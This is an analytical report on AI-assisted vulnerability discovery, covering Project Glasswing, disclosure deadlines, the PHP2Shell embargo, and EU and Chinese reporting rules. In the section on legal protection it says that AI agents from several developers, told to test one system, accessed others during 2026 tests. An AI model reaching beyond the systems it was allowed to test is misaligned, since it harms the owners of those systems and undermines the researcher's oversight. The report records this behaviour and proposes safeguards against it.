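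Repairs kept pace, at least for the flaws that became public. Mosk looked at flaws reported to the firms by the Zero Day Initiative, which passes outside researchers' discoveries to the makers of the affected products. The firms took no longer than before to fix these flaws, and the estimates rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. The teams that package Linux for users also shipped fixes for flaws in the US firms' software as quickly as before, taking a median of one day.

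Outside researchers, who did not have Mythos, moved to other code. Mosk tracked people and teams credited with finding a flaw in 2024. After the launch, those who had worked only on the Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there than researchers who had never worked on it, and about two and a half times as many in the code of other non-Chinese makers. They were as likely as before to report something in a given month. But the numbers are small. Even researchers who had done most of their work on Glasswing code reported only about one fewer flaw there every two years, and part of the drop may reflect a shift that had already begun.

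The results on attacks are harder to interpret. Before the launch, attackers used 1.4% of the Glasswing firms' flaws within a month. After the launch, that share fell by 0.9 percentage points relative to Chinese firms. Mosk repeated the comparison with 26 large non-Chinese firms outside the original programme, but only up to May, because some of them may have joined in June.

| Effect of access on | Compared with Chinese firms | Compared with 26 large non-Chinese firms |
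|---|---|---|
| Number of flaws disclosed | +120% | +40% |
| Share exploited within a month | −0.9 points | −0.6 points (not significant) |
| Share exploited within three months | −0.8 points (not significant) | −1.2 points |
| Share already exploited when published | −0.8 points | −0.9 points |

These falls do not mean that access prevented attacks, because the number of exploited flaws stayed at about 6.5 a month across all 13 firms. Before the launch, that was 1.9% of the roughly 340 flaws published each month. If the firms publish two thirds more flaws and attackers still exploit 6.5, the share drops to about 1.1% even though just as many flaws are exploited. Mosk therefore calls the decline "suggestive rather than established". The counts are also too small to rule out a moderate rise or fall in attacks.

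It is still reassuring that attacks did not visibly increase, even though researchers wrote public exploit code for the new flaws about as often as for the old ones. Attackers use far fewer than 12% of flaws, the share at which fixing would start to increase total exposure in the earlier example. If early access does stop zero-day attacks, the effect should show up later, because attackers had mostly prepared the zero-days of mid-2026 before the launch.

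### How well the evidence holds up

Anthropic chose large American software companies that might have pulled ahead in 2026 anyway. Mosk checked for this and found that the two groups were not diverging in the months before access, and that a simulated launch in April 2025 showed no effect. These checks cannot rule out the influence of something else that happened in spring 2026. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 sixteen days after the Glasswing announcement, and Chinese firms could not use that model either, so the comparison may attribute some of GPT-5.5's effect to Mythos.

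The 26 large non-Chinese firms had no such handicap, and the increase measured against them is only about 40%. Much of the difference comes from timing. The Glasswing firms' lead over the Chinese firms was also modest at first, at roughly 27% in the first month of access and 68% in the second, and it grew later. The evidence suggests that access raised disclosures substantially, but the doubling is uncertain.

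Who found the flaws is also a reason for caution. At the average Glasswing firm, the number of flaws found by its own staff rose from about 4 a month to 32, which is the best evidence that the model worked. But these finds account for only about a third of the total rise, or two fifths on a broader count. Reports from outsiders roughly tripled, mostly from people who had not been credited with any finds in 2024. Some of the increase may therefore come from newcomers who used public AI models to search popular American software for flaws.

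Chinese firms are also an imperfect comparison group. Two router makers, Tenda and TOTOLINK, account for more than two fifths of the Chinese firms' flaws, and Chinese law restricts what researchers may publish and share abroad. Constant restrictions would not bias the result, but a tightening in April would, and Mosk found no sign of one. When the comparison includes only the 27 best-known Chinese technology firms, the increase is about 90%. The figures on attacks are less reliable, because attackers used only eight of the Chinese firms' flaws within three months of publication in this period, and evidence of attacks on Chinese products typically appears about half a year late.

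Mosk counts only flaws that became public, so the study cannot show how many remain in the code or how many operators installed the patches.

### How long the lead lasts

Critics doubt that defenders gain much of a head start. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier rejects the idea that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, and objects that Anthropic asks for trust while withholding details. Independent test results partly address these objections. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, used a test called ExploitBench to measure the share of attack goals that models achieved. According to figures that Mosk cites, Mythos Preview scored 57.2, GPT-5.5 scored 40.7 and Anthropic's best public model at the time scored 38.1. However, ExploitBench measures writing exploits, and a model that is far ahead at that may not be as far ahead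 at finding flaws.

The lead over American rivals was short. GPT-5.5 matched the original Mythos score on AISI's simulated company network within weeks, and Anthropic's public model followed in June. Both models came with safeguards, so neither gave attackers access to its full capabilities.

Open-weight models are the better measure of when defenders lose their lead. AISI found a lag of four to seven months for the Chinese models DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.2. If that lag holds, open-weight models would match Mythos Preview, announced in April, between August and November 2026, and GPT-6 Astra, released in September, between January and April 2027. The second estimate fits the NCSC's expectation for 2027. The wait could be longer for a model that was an unusually large advance, and GLM-5.2 scored only 21.4 on ExploitBench in the summer. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have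 models of Mythos's class within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards.

A lead of four to seven months matters only if repairs are quick. Before Glasswing, its member firms typically took about 109 days to fix a flaw reported by the Zero Day Initiative. If a firm finds a flaw on the first day of a four-month lead and takes that long to fix it, operators have about two weeks to install the patch before attackers catch up. If the share of unpatched systems halves every 30 days, about 74% are still unpatched by then. With a seven-month lead, operators have about 104 days, and only 9% are still unpatched. Flaws found later leave less time. Cutting the repair time from 109 days to 30 would give operators as much extra time as lengthening the lead by almost three months.

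### Finding more than anyone can fix

Defenders with access to a model also need people to act on what it finds. In its May update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic reported more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in the first weeks and acknowledged that progress now depended on verifying, disclosing and patching them. Mosk's estimate amounts to about 470 extra disclosures a month across the 13 firms. At that rate, publishing 10,000 would take almost two years. The comparison is rough because the two figures cover different groups of organisations, but the backlog would clearly last longer than the defenders' head start.

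Open-source projects show the problem most plainly. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) examines Anthropic's public record of disclosures after almost five months. Of 26,153 findings, 2,736 had reached the record and 202 were marked as fixed, although Anthropic's own dashboard gave 421 as fixed. Eighteen flaws already had patches when Anthropic reported them, so other people were finding the same flaws while its reports waited. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, but the counts come from Anthropic's records, and Anthropic also blames slow human checking.

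Supporters can reply that the large firms in Mosk's study did keep up, and that many Glasswing members now also use the model to write patches. But those firms have some of the best-paid security teams in the world, unlike a water company. Anthropic (2026) conceded in October that the project had not yet reduced cyber risk enough. It launched a programme that sends engineers to defenders of critical infrastructure and another that scans open-source projects for free. A programme that hands out only a model will therefore mostly help organisations that were already strong, though this is not an argument against early access itself.

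### Countries and companies left outside

Anthropic's terms exclude companies in China and Russia, and the launch partners were all American. Mosk compares the effect to an export control set by a private firm. Supporters of the exclusion argue that states that attack other countries' networks should not receive a tool for doing so. Excluded countries still get some of the benefit. A Chinese hospital that runs Windows or Linux can install the same patches as an American one, and Mosk found that a few outside researchers turned some of their attention to Chinese code. Excluded countries are at the greatest disadvantage with software they make themselves.

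Allied countries' access depends on decisions made in the United States. The June expansion included organisations in more than 15 countries, and NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA also received the model, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). Ten days later, the export control directive cut off foreign users' access to Mythos 5. A European power company that had built its security work around the model would have lost it without warning. Allies could reduce this risk by negotiating guaranteed access or by keeping an open-weight model ready as a substitute, though the substitute would be several months behind.

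Developers also decide which companies get an advantage over their competitors. In April the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks could use Mythos Preview while many of their competitors could not, and JPMorganChase had it before other large banks. Anthropic has not published the names of the 150 organisations it added in June, so outsiders cannot judge the selection. Its October rules are fairer, because they list the evidence an applicant needs and let rejected applicants try again after seven days. Under the order, a public authority would help choose partners, but officials can have favourites too, and a classified process makes favouritism hard to detect. Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body with members from companies and governments might eventually be the best home for such projects.

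## Rules for disclosing vulnerabilities

Anyone who finds a flaw in someone else's software, with or without an AI model, has information that would help the maker fix it and an attacker exploit it. The finder first has to decide whom to tell. Besides the maker, this may include companies that redistribute the code, which need time to prepare their own updates. If the maker does not answer, the finder can turn to a coordinator such as CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that passes on such reports. Some governments also require makers to tell the authorities about flaws.

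The finder must also choose how long to wait for a fix and how much to publish, from the fact that a flaw exists to a working exploit. A flaw that attackers are already exploiting needs separate treatment, because secrecy no longer keeps it from them.

### Secrecy, full disclosure and deadlines

If the finder keeps quiet indefinitely, the maker can take as long as it likes to fix the flaw, since its customers do not know they are at risk. In the 1990s, many researchers became frustrated with slow makers and practised full disclosure, posting every detail of a flaw to mailing lists such as Bugtraq as soon as they found it. An operator could then switch off the faulty feature at once, but attackers got the details too. Coordinated disclosure with a deadline is a compromise between silence and full disclosure. CERT/CC adopted a 45-day deadline in 2000, and Google Project Zero, a team that searches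 widely used software for flaws, made 90 days the best-known standard after 2014.

Google Project Zero (2019) tells the maker in each report that it has 90 days to release a fix. If the maker meets that deadline, Project Zero publishes the report 30 days after the fix to give operators time to install it. Otherwise, it publishes the report at the deadline. For flaws that attackers are already using, the deadline is 7 days, with up to 3 days' grace.

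Makers usually meet the deadline. By July 2019, Project Zero had reported 1,585 flaws and published only 66 without a fix. Schoen's *A walk through Project Zero metrics* (2022) gives an average repair time of 52 days in 2021, down from about 80 days three years earlier. Without a comparison group, these figures can't show whether the deadline sped up repairs, since makers may have been getting faster anyway. But the large firms in Mosk's study typically took about 109 days to fix flaws reported by the Zero Day Initiative, which allows 120. The two programs report different flaws, so the comparison is weak evidence, but it suggests that makers use much of the time they are given.

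### How long should the deadline be?

In *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, Arora, Telang and Xu (2008) treated the disclosure deadline as a way to correct the software maker's incentives. The maker pays the whole cost of hurrying a patch but bears only part of the damage when attackers break into its customers' systems, so it typically takes longer than is best for society. A coordinator cannot order a faster patch, but it can threaten to publish the vulnerability, and publication would increase both the damage and the maker's share of it.

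As a simplified example, suppose a patch that takes τ days costs the maker 3,600/τ thousand dollars, so a 60-day patch costs $60,000 and a 30-day patch costs $120,000. While the flaw is secret, customers lose $1,000 a day to the few attackers who know of it. If the flaw becomes public before the patch is ready, those losses rise to $10,000 a day. The maker bears a quarter of customers' losses and chooses the patch date that minimizes its own total cost.

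| Deadline | Day of the patch | Cost of repair | Customers' losses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (secrecy) | 120 | $30,000 | $120,000 | $150,000 |
| 60 days | 60 | $60,000 | $60,000 | $120,000 |
| 30 days | 38 | $95,000 | $109,000 | $204,000 |
| Immediate publication | 38 | $95,000 | $379,000 | $474,000 |

The 60-day deadline gives the lowest total. With a 30-day deadline, finishing eight days late costs the maker less than working any faster, and the outcome is worse than under secrecy. The original model also covers patch quality, which a longer deadline does not always improve, and workarounds such as switching off a feature. If some customers can use a workaround, the best deadline is shorter, although customers who cannot use one may be worse off.

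In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang (2010) tested whether publication hurries software makers. They combined records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, a security information company, and used a hazard model, which estimates the chance that a maker without a patch will release one on a given day. Disclosure raised that chance to nearly two and a half times its previous level. If the chance stays constant over time, a maker that would have taken 100 days takes about 40. Open-source projects were faster than commercial makers, and severe flaws were fixed sooner. However, the data are more than twenty years old, and attacks that follow publication might hurry a maker even if publication did not embarrass it.

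Publication also speeds up attacks. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (Mitra and Ransbotham, 2015) compared attacks on flaws that finders had disclosed in full with attacks on flaws disclosed through more limited channels. It used alerts from intrusion detection systems, which flag known attack patterns in network traffic, at a security company's client firms, and modelled how attacks on each flaw spread across the firms. After full disclosure, the first attack came sooner, and attacks spread faster and reached more firms, though the total volume of attacks did not change. Earlier attacks still do more harm, because fewer operators have patched. The effect of full disclosure was larger when many flaws were appearing at once, as they are in 2026.

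Together, the two studies suggest a rough test for publishing a flaw at once. Suppose the maker takes 100 days to fix a flaw reported privately and 40 days to fix a published one. If attackers already have the flaw, publication saves 60 days of exposure. If they do not, it can add 40. Immediate publication is therefore better only if the chance that attackers already have the flaw is above 40%. Researchers in 2017 measured rediscovery rates between about 6% and 22%, which favours a private report. Once a flaw is under attack, the chance is 100%, and a deadline of a few days makes sense.

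### What AI changes

AI makes it more likely that several people, including attackers, will find the same flaw. This strengthens the case for a shorter deadline, but shortening it works only as far as makers can speed up their repairs. In the example, if secret attacks cost $4,000 a day instead of $1,000, the ideal repair time falls from 60 days to 30. But the maker would still miss any deadline shorter than 38 days, so 38 days is the best deadline a coordinator can set. If AI also halved the cost of a quick repair, the best deadline would fall to about 27 days.

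More finders also make vulnerabilities harder to keep secret, because each one might talk. In *PHP2Shell*, Moussouris (2026) recalls a flaw that Dan Kaminsky found in 2008 in the system that translates internet names into addresses. Kaminsky begged other researchers not to speculate in public until people had patched, but a security company accidentally published the details 13 days after the patches came out. If each party to an embargo has an independent 2% chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak is 18% with ten parties and 64% with fifty.

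The time between a patch and an attack has also become very short for some flaws. On 17 July 2026, WordPress, a program for running websites, released an emergency patch for a flaw that let anyone take over a standard installation without a password. Attackers were exploiting the flaw about 90 minutes later, according to UT Austin RSOC's *Ninety minutes from patch to attack* (2026). Withholding the technical details for 30 days does little good if attackers can work them out from the patch within hours.

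Deadlines are also designed for makers that receive a manageable number of reports. By 2 November, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 open-source projects, which had patched 629 of them. Publishing the rest on schedule would reveal as many as 4,458 unpatched flaws to attackers. But if a finder lets its deadlines pass without publishing, makers learn that they can ignore them. In June, VulnCheck counted ten unpublished findings that were past Anthropic's 90-day deadline and 168 more that would reach it within a month.

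Anthropic publishes a ledger with a hash for each finding, which is a short code computed from the finding's details. The hash reveals nothing about the flaw, but once the details are published, anyone can check that they match it. Outsiders can see from the ledger how many findings are awaiting disclosure, but an operator cannot tell whether any of them affects its own systems.

### The AI developers' policies

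Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all report flaws privately first, but they differ on how long a maker may keep them private.

Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* keeps the 90-day deadline for reports made before 1 January 2027. For later reports, Anthropic aims to publish critical and high-severity flaws after 30 days and all others after 45, or once a patch is out, if sooner. A software maker that is making progress on a fix can ask for another 14 days. If the maker has not replied within 15 days, Anthropic tries to bring in an outside coordinator. A person normally reviews each report. Anthropic labels the reports as AI-generated and includes a suggested patch where it can. When it has many flaws to report to one project, it agrees on a pace with that project.

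OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) sets no deadline for making a flaw public. OpenAI usually publishes only if the maker agrees, but may publish without consent if attackers are using the flaw or the maker does not respond or act diligently. It may tell CISA or another coordinator instead of the public. The lack of a deadline gives makers time for difficult repairs, but puts less pressure on slow makers to finish.

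| | Google Project Zero | Anthropic, from January 2027 | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal deadline | 90 days | 30 or 45 days, by severity | None |
| If attackers already use the flaw | 7 days, plus up to 3 | 7 days, plus up to 7 | May publish without consent |
| Full details after a patch | 30 days later | Usually 30 days later | Usually with the maker's consent |
| Public notice before a fix | Product and deadline, within about a week | A hash | None by default |

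In July 2025, Google began a trial of early public notice. About a week after reporting a flaw, Project Zero names the maker and the product, without technical details, so that companies that build on the product know to expect a fix (Willis, 2025). Big Sleep, Google's AI system for finding flaws, follows the same policy. Schneier (2025), in *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, had mixed feelings about the idea. Early notice has since become riskier, because a product's name may be enough to point a strong model at the right code.

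Contracts can also limit what other organisations disclose when they use the developers' models to find flaws. Anthropic at first required Glasswing partners to keep findings inside the programme. Quartz (2026) reported that in May 2026 Anthropic let them share findings with regulators, maintainers and the public, as long as they followed responsible-disclosure standards.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

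PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites, severely strained these rules in October. The trouble began two years earlier, according to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026). After an outside audit in 2024, a developer fixing one of the reported problems noticed another. PHP limits how much memory each request may use. If a request reached the limit at the wrong moment, PHP could leave half-built data behind and later treat it as valid, which might allow an attacker to corrupt the server's memory.

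Nobody had a working attack at the time. The security team drafted several fixes, but each risked breaking existing software or opening a new weakness. The team decided by consensus and could not agree on one. The foundation later called the delay "a structural failure".

In July 2026 the security firm Calif began auditing PHP under Patch the Planet, an OpenAI programme for open-source software. On 11 August it reported that an attacker could use a memory fault in PHP to run code on a server without logging in. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying fault that day, and the security firm Wiz reported further ways to attack it on 24 August. A related flaw also needed fixing, because it could let PHP go on using memory left over from an earlier visitor's request. The two flaws became known as PHP2Shell.

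The foundation kept the embargo while it worked on the fixes and shared them with large web hosts and distributors. On 20 October, two days before the planned release, the flaws' CVE numbers began circulating online. The team brought the release forward by a day, to 14:00 UTC on 21 October. Redmond (2026), in *Critical PHP Security Release Coming Tomorrow (October 21)*, quotes the team's warning that it might release the fixes even earlier if details leaked or attacks began. Half an hour after the announcement, Calif mistakenly posted a video of its exploit.

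Chainguard, which distributes ready-to-run software packages, had received the patch under the embargo. It shipped packages containing the fix at 07:41 UTC on 21 October, more than six hours before the official release. Its chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said the company did so because attacks had begun. According to Moussouris, Lorenc also said his team had found the same flaws in one night with a frontier model, after a researcher mentioned that a PHP bug was coming.

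The PHP Foundation objected that it had found no working public exploit, and Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, argued that the reports of attacks did not hold up. Other evidence suggests that attackers had started early. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the first attempts to 17 October, and Amazon also detected some exploitation before the flaws became public. Even so, Chainguard's release protected only its own customers, while anyone could study the fix for six hours before most operators could get it. If the evidence of attacks was good enough, it would have been better for PHP to release the patch to everyone immediately.

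The feared mass attacks did not come, at least at first, and in December Irei (2026) asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had overreacted. OffSeq, a security company that runs decoy servers to record attempted attacks, recorded the first request resembling an exploit about 16 hours before the patch and had counted only nine source addresses by 22 October (*PHP2Shell in the wild*, 2026). In late October Sanabria, a security analyst, knew of attackers exploiting decoys but of no real breaches. Soon afterwards Corvin (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* that attackers linked to China had compromised 24 firewalls and broken into a network connected to the US government. A few capable attackers therefore seem to have used the flaws while most others could not.

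Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet*, credits the embargo, which largely held, but also luck, because the flaws were hard to exploit. The public exploits did not work, according to Sanabria, and the companies with working ones kept them private. Unlike in the WordPress case, withholding the details even after the patch probably helped.

The danger continued after the release. The flaws affected PHP versions as old as 5.4, but the fixes covered only 7.4 and later, and many servers run outdated versions. On 19 November, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reported seven more critical flaws, one caused by an incomplete fix for PHP2Shell.

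### The case for shorter and longer deadlines

PHP took 71 days to release a patch after Calif's report. Under Anthropic's new policy, with one extension, the details would have been due for publication on 24 September, almost four weeks before the patch. Anthropic can wait longer for exceptionally complex repairs and might well have done so here, but a software maker cannot count on that. Supporters of longer deadlines can also cite the incomplete fix, which shows how hard it is to repair code that nearly every request uses.

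Supporters of shorter deadlines can also cite this case. PHP's developers had known of the underlying fault since 2024 but made fixing it their top priority only when outsiders showed that it was exploitable. At least one attacker also seems to have had an exploit before the release, so every extra week of embargo carried a risk. That risk grows as AI helps attackers find more flaws on their own.

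In June 2026 Melissa Hathaway, a former White House cybersecurity adviser, published *Responsible Disclosure in the Age of AI*. Its abstract calls for governments, software makers, infrastructure operators and emergency responders to treat disclosure as a joint national and international effort (reprinted in Schneier 2026, *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI*). Hathaway wants faster repairs, large-scale coordination of patching and sustained investment in automatic repair tools. She believes the time left to act before attackers do is shrinking. If these measures worked, software makers could meet shorter disclosure deadlines.

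Readers of Schneier's blog were less convinced. One objected that Hathaway does not explain why the window should last 12 to 24 months. Another, Clive Robinson, expected a very large initial workload that would soon shrink, because AI is mostly finding old and familiar kinds of mistakes. If Robinson is right, makers may need extra time only until they clear the backlog. But new code keeps adding flaws, so the workload may not shrink as much as he expects.

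Microsoft's *From capability to responsibility* argues for phased disclosure based on risk and on how much software makers can realistically repair. Microsoft has an interest in this because it makes software and would benefit from more time, but a volunteer project with a hundred reports in its inbox also needs more time and has far fewer people. No single deadline suits both. Thirty days is a reasonable target for a well-staffed company with an isolated flaw, but a shared component like PHP may need more.

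Agreeing on a pace for reports, as Anthropic does, helps small projects but can delay fixes, because the deadline starts only when the maintainer receives the report. A flaw that waits two months in Anthropic's queue and then has a 30-day deadline can remain unfixed for as long as one reported immediately under the old 90-day rule, and the maintainer does not know about it for the first two months. Finders could limit this problem by reporting the most dangerous flaws first and publishing how long reports wait.

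### Legal protection for researchers

A disclosure policy is of little use if researchers fear prosecution for finding flaws. The legal risk depends on where they look. Anyone may generally look for flaws in open-source code such as PHP on their own computer. But testing a hospital's live website for the same flaws can mean entering a system without permission, even if the researcher copies nothing and reports the problem the same day.

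The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 made unauthorised access a crime, whatever the motive, and included no defence for security research. Section 3A, added later, makes it a crime to supply a tool believing it is likely to be used for an offence, which worries people who write exploits to test defences. The CyberUp campaign, backed by security companies, has pressed for a statutory defence. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was looking at one for researchers who find and report flaws and respect certain safeguards.

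Critics fear that intruders would claim to be researchers when caught. Lawmakers can reduce this risk by attaching conditions to legal protection. Portugal exempted good-faith research from punishment in 2025, provided that researchers report what they find promptly, take no more data than they need and seek no payment beyond their normal professional earnings. The exemption does not cover anyone who uses phishing or takes a service offline.

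In the United States, the Justice Department told federal prosecutors in 2022 not to bring charges under the main computer crime law for good-faith security research. The policy does not bind state prosecutors or stop a company from suing. Copyright law also restricts researchers, since Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act limits breaking the digital locks that protect software. Security researchers rely on an exemption that officials reconsider every three years. *Policy Pulse* (2026) lists 28 September 2026 as the Copyright Office's deadline for comments on the latest renewal petitions.

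AI agents make good faith harder to define. A researcher may have permission to test one system and tell an agent to test only that system, but the agent may access another, as models from several developers did during tests in 2026. A defence based only on the researcher's intentions would excuse careless supervision. Lawmakers could instead require researchers to restrict which systems an agent can reach, keep a record of its actions and report any unintended access promptly.

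## Compulsory reporting of flaws to governments, and what governments do with them

In the EU and China, software makers must report certain flaws to the authorities within days, often before a patch exists. The United States and the United Kingdom impose no such general duty, and the American clearinghouse relies on voluntary reports. Compulsory reporting can protect operators if officials pass on a useful warning. But it also gives early knowledge of unfixed flaws to governments, which have spies and military hackers, and it collects those flaws in databases that others might break into.

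### What the EU requires

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers most hardware and software sold in the Union. Its design rules apply from December 2027, but the reporting duty in Article 14 took effect earlier. The duty applies to manufacturers wherever they are based, as well as to importers and distributors that sell a product under their own name.

Most flaws never have to be reported, because the maker must report a flaw only if attackers are actively exploiting it. This means there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used the flaw on a system without the owner's permission. A researcher's private report to the maker does not meet this test, even if it includes a working exploit. The thousands of flaws that Anthropic has reported to open-source projects would therefore not qualify unless attackers were also using them. The maker must also report severe incidents that affect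 a product's security, such as intruders slipping malicious code into an update.

The Act, as published on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, sets three deadlines for an exploited flaw.

| Report | Deadline | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | 24 hours after the maker becomes aware | The exploited flaw, and the EU countries where the maker knows the product is available |
| Notification | 72 hours after the maker becomes aware | The general nature of the flaw and the exploit, what users can do, and how sensitive the information is |
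| Final report | 14 days after a fix or workaround is available | Severity and impact, details of the fix, and anything known about the attacker |

For a severe incident, the final report is due a month after the notification. Article 14 sets no deadline for patching a flaw, so a maker that needs six months to produce any remedy files its final report on the flaw only after that. In the meantime, it must tell affected users about the flaw and how to protect themselves. If it is slow to do so, the authorities may tell them instead.

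The maker files each report once, on a platform run by the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. The report goes to ENISA and to a national computer security incident response team (CSIRT), normally in the country where the maker takes most of its security decisions. That team must forward it without delay to its counterparts wherever the product is available. If the product is available across the EU, 27 national teams and ENISA could all receive the report. If each of these 28 recipients had an independent 2% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak would be 43%, compared with 4% if only the first two received it.

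The first team may therefore delay forwarding a report, under conditions set out in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/881* (2026). The risks of sharing must outweigh the benefits, and restrictions on how recipients handle the report must be insufficient. In addition, at least one of these conditions must hold:

- The maker expects to have a fix or other effective remedy within 72 hours.
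- The report contains enough information for someone to build an exploit.
- The other teams can protect their countries with only part of the information.
- The first team is acting as a go-between in a coordinated disclosure.

The team may also withhold reports from a counterpart that has been hacked or cannot keep them secret, and it may stop forwarding reports through the platform if the platform is compromised.

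ENISA normally receives everything the maker files, but at the 72-hour stage the maker can invoke "particularly exceptional circumstances". These apply if attackers have exploited the flaw in only one member state, or if sharing would harm that state's essential interests or create an imminent high risk. ENISA then receives only an outline, and the national team decides when to share the rest, according to ENISA's guidance. ENISA can recommend that the team share the full report, but the Act does not let it require this.

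### The first three months

The reporting duty has applied since 11 September 2026, according to the European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026) and NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) says the reporting platform opened the same day. According to Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations*, makers must report exploited flaws even in products they sold years ago and no longer support, but not exploitation they knew about before the start date. Stewards, the Act's term for organisations that support open-source projects, have until December 2027 to comply.

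The day before the duty began, the German digital industry association Bitkom reported in a press release, *Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), that only three in ten companies were prepared. The German government's first assessment, made by 1 December, found that reporting was working but that there were problems with testing bodies and capacity, according to heise online's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). ENISA upgraded the platform on 20 October and again on 4 November. None of this shows whether the reports have sped up a fix or stopped an attack, and ENISA's first report on trends is not due until September 2028.

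Makers have to enter each report by hand because the platform still has no direct connection to their systems. To save time in an emergency, ENISA lets a new representative file up to 20 reports before the national team has confirmed that the person works for the maker. An impostor could also use this allowance to file false reports.

The platform does not record when a maker became aware of an exploited flaw, according to cyberresilienceact.eu (2026), an independent guide to the Act, so officials cannot tell from the report alone whether the maker met the 24-hour deadline. Breaches of Article 14 can bring fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover. The date can also be disputed. Chainguard and the PHP Foundation, for example, disagreed about whether attacks on PHP2Shell had begun.

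### China's 48-hour rule

China's Regulations on the Management of Network Product Security Vulnerabilities took effect on 1 September 2021. Makers of hardware and software must report a flaw in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of learning of it, whether or not anyone is exploiting it. The report must include the affected versions and the flaw's technical characteristics. Nobody may give details of an unpublished flaw to foreign organisations or individuals other than the product's maker. Anyone who wants to publish a flaw before there is a fix needs the maker's agreement and an assessment by the authorities.

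The EU thus receives outlines of a few flaws that at least one attacker already knows about, while China receives technical details of many flaws that attackers may not know about. Supporters of the Chinese rule can point out that it also requires makers to fix flaws promptly and bans publishing attack tools. With full details, officials can also check a maker's fix or warn operators before any attack.

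China showed within months that it took early reporting seriously. In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a widely used open-source logging program, and reported it privately to the maintainers, in line with coordinated disclosure. The ministry still suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not told it promptly.

*Sleight of Hand*, a 2023 report by Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, found that the ministry shares the flaw reports it receives with China's national incident response centre, CNCERT/CC, and with the Ministry of Public Security. CNCERT/CC works with partners that include the Beijing office of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, and a security company that has worked with the military. Intelligence officers could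 therefore learn of a flaw before the product's maker has released a patch. The Ministry of State Security also runs a separate vulnerability database, to which about 150 companies contribute.

There is some indirect evidence that China uses these reports for attacks. In its *Digital Defense Report 2022*, Microsoft said that Chinese groups were using more zero-days and that this probably reflected the first full year of the rule. Google's threat analysts attributed 7 zero-days to Chinese state-backed groups in 2022, 12 in 2023 and 5 in 2024. These numbers are too small and erratic to show a trend. Chinese hackers had also exploited four zero-days in Microsoft's Exchange email software in early 2021, before the rule existed.

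Cary and Del Rosso show that intelligence agencies can obtain the reports, but they do not link any particular report to an attack. Someone who discovers an exploit usually cannot tell whether the attacker read about the flaw in a government database, bought it or found it independently. In addition, many of the zero-days that Chinese groups used were in foreign products, whose makers may never have reported them to Beijing.

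Attacks on Microsoft's SharePoint software in July 2025 added to the suspicion. Microsoft gives selected security companies advance details of its patches so that they can prepare defences. The attacks began the day before the first patches came out, and Microsoft blamed groups linked to China. Bloomberg reported that Microsoft looked into a possible leak from the programme and then stopped sending sample exploit code to companies in countries that require them to report flaws to the government. How the attackers learned of the flaws is still not publicly known, but the change gave Chinese defenders less early warning.

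### Whether to fix a flaw or keep it

Democracies also keep some flaws secret. An intelligence agency that finds a flaw in Windows could use it to read a foreign general's email, but hospitals and power companies at home run Windows too. If the agency tells Microsoft, the company can fix the flaw, which would protect the hospitals and power companies but also stop the agency from using it.

The United States decides whether to disclose a flaw or keep it secret through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose charter the White House published in November 2017. The process covers newly discovered flaws that are not publicly known. An agency that finds one submits it to a secretariat at the National Security Agency (NSA) with a recommendation, and other agencies have five business days to respond. If they disagree, the case goes to a board that includes the CIA and the Defense Department,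 as well as Commerce, Treasury and Homeland Security. The board tries to reach consensus and votes if it can't. If it decides to keep a flaw secret, it reviews that decision every year.

On the defensive side, the board considers how widely people use the product, how much damage an attack could do, how likely others are to find the flaw and whether operators would install a patch. It weighs these against the flaw's value for intelligence, policing or military operations, and asks whether the agency could get the same result another way. It also considers relations with companies and allies. It can choose an option between full disclosure and secrecy, such as telling allied governments or publishing a workaround without explaining the flaw.

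The biggest exception is for agreements with foreign or commercial partners, which can restrict what the government may disclose. In 2016 the FBI paid an outside company to unlock an iPhone used by one of the attackers in a mass shooting in San Bernardino, California. The FBI said it had nothing to submit for review because it had not bought the technical details. An agency can therefore avoid the review process by paying to use a tool without learning how it works.

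Little is public about the results. The NSA said in 2015 that it had disclosed 91% of the flaws that went through its internal review. The first official figures show that agencies disclosed 39 flaws in fiscal year 2023, including ten they had withheld in earlier years. The number they still withhold is secret. Counts are also a poor measure of risk, because one flaw in Windows can matter more than dozens in obscure products.

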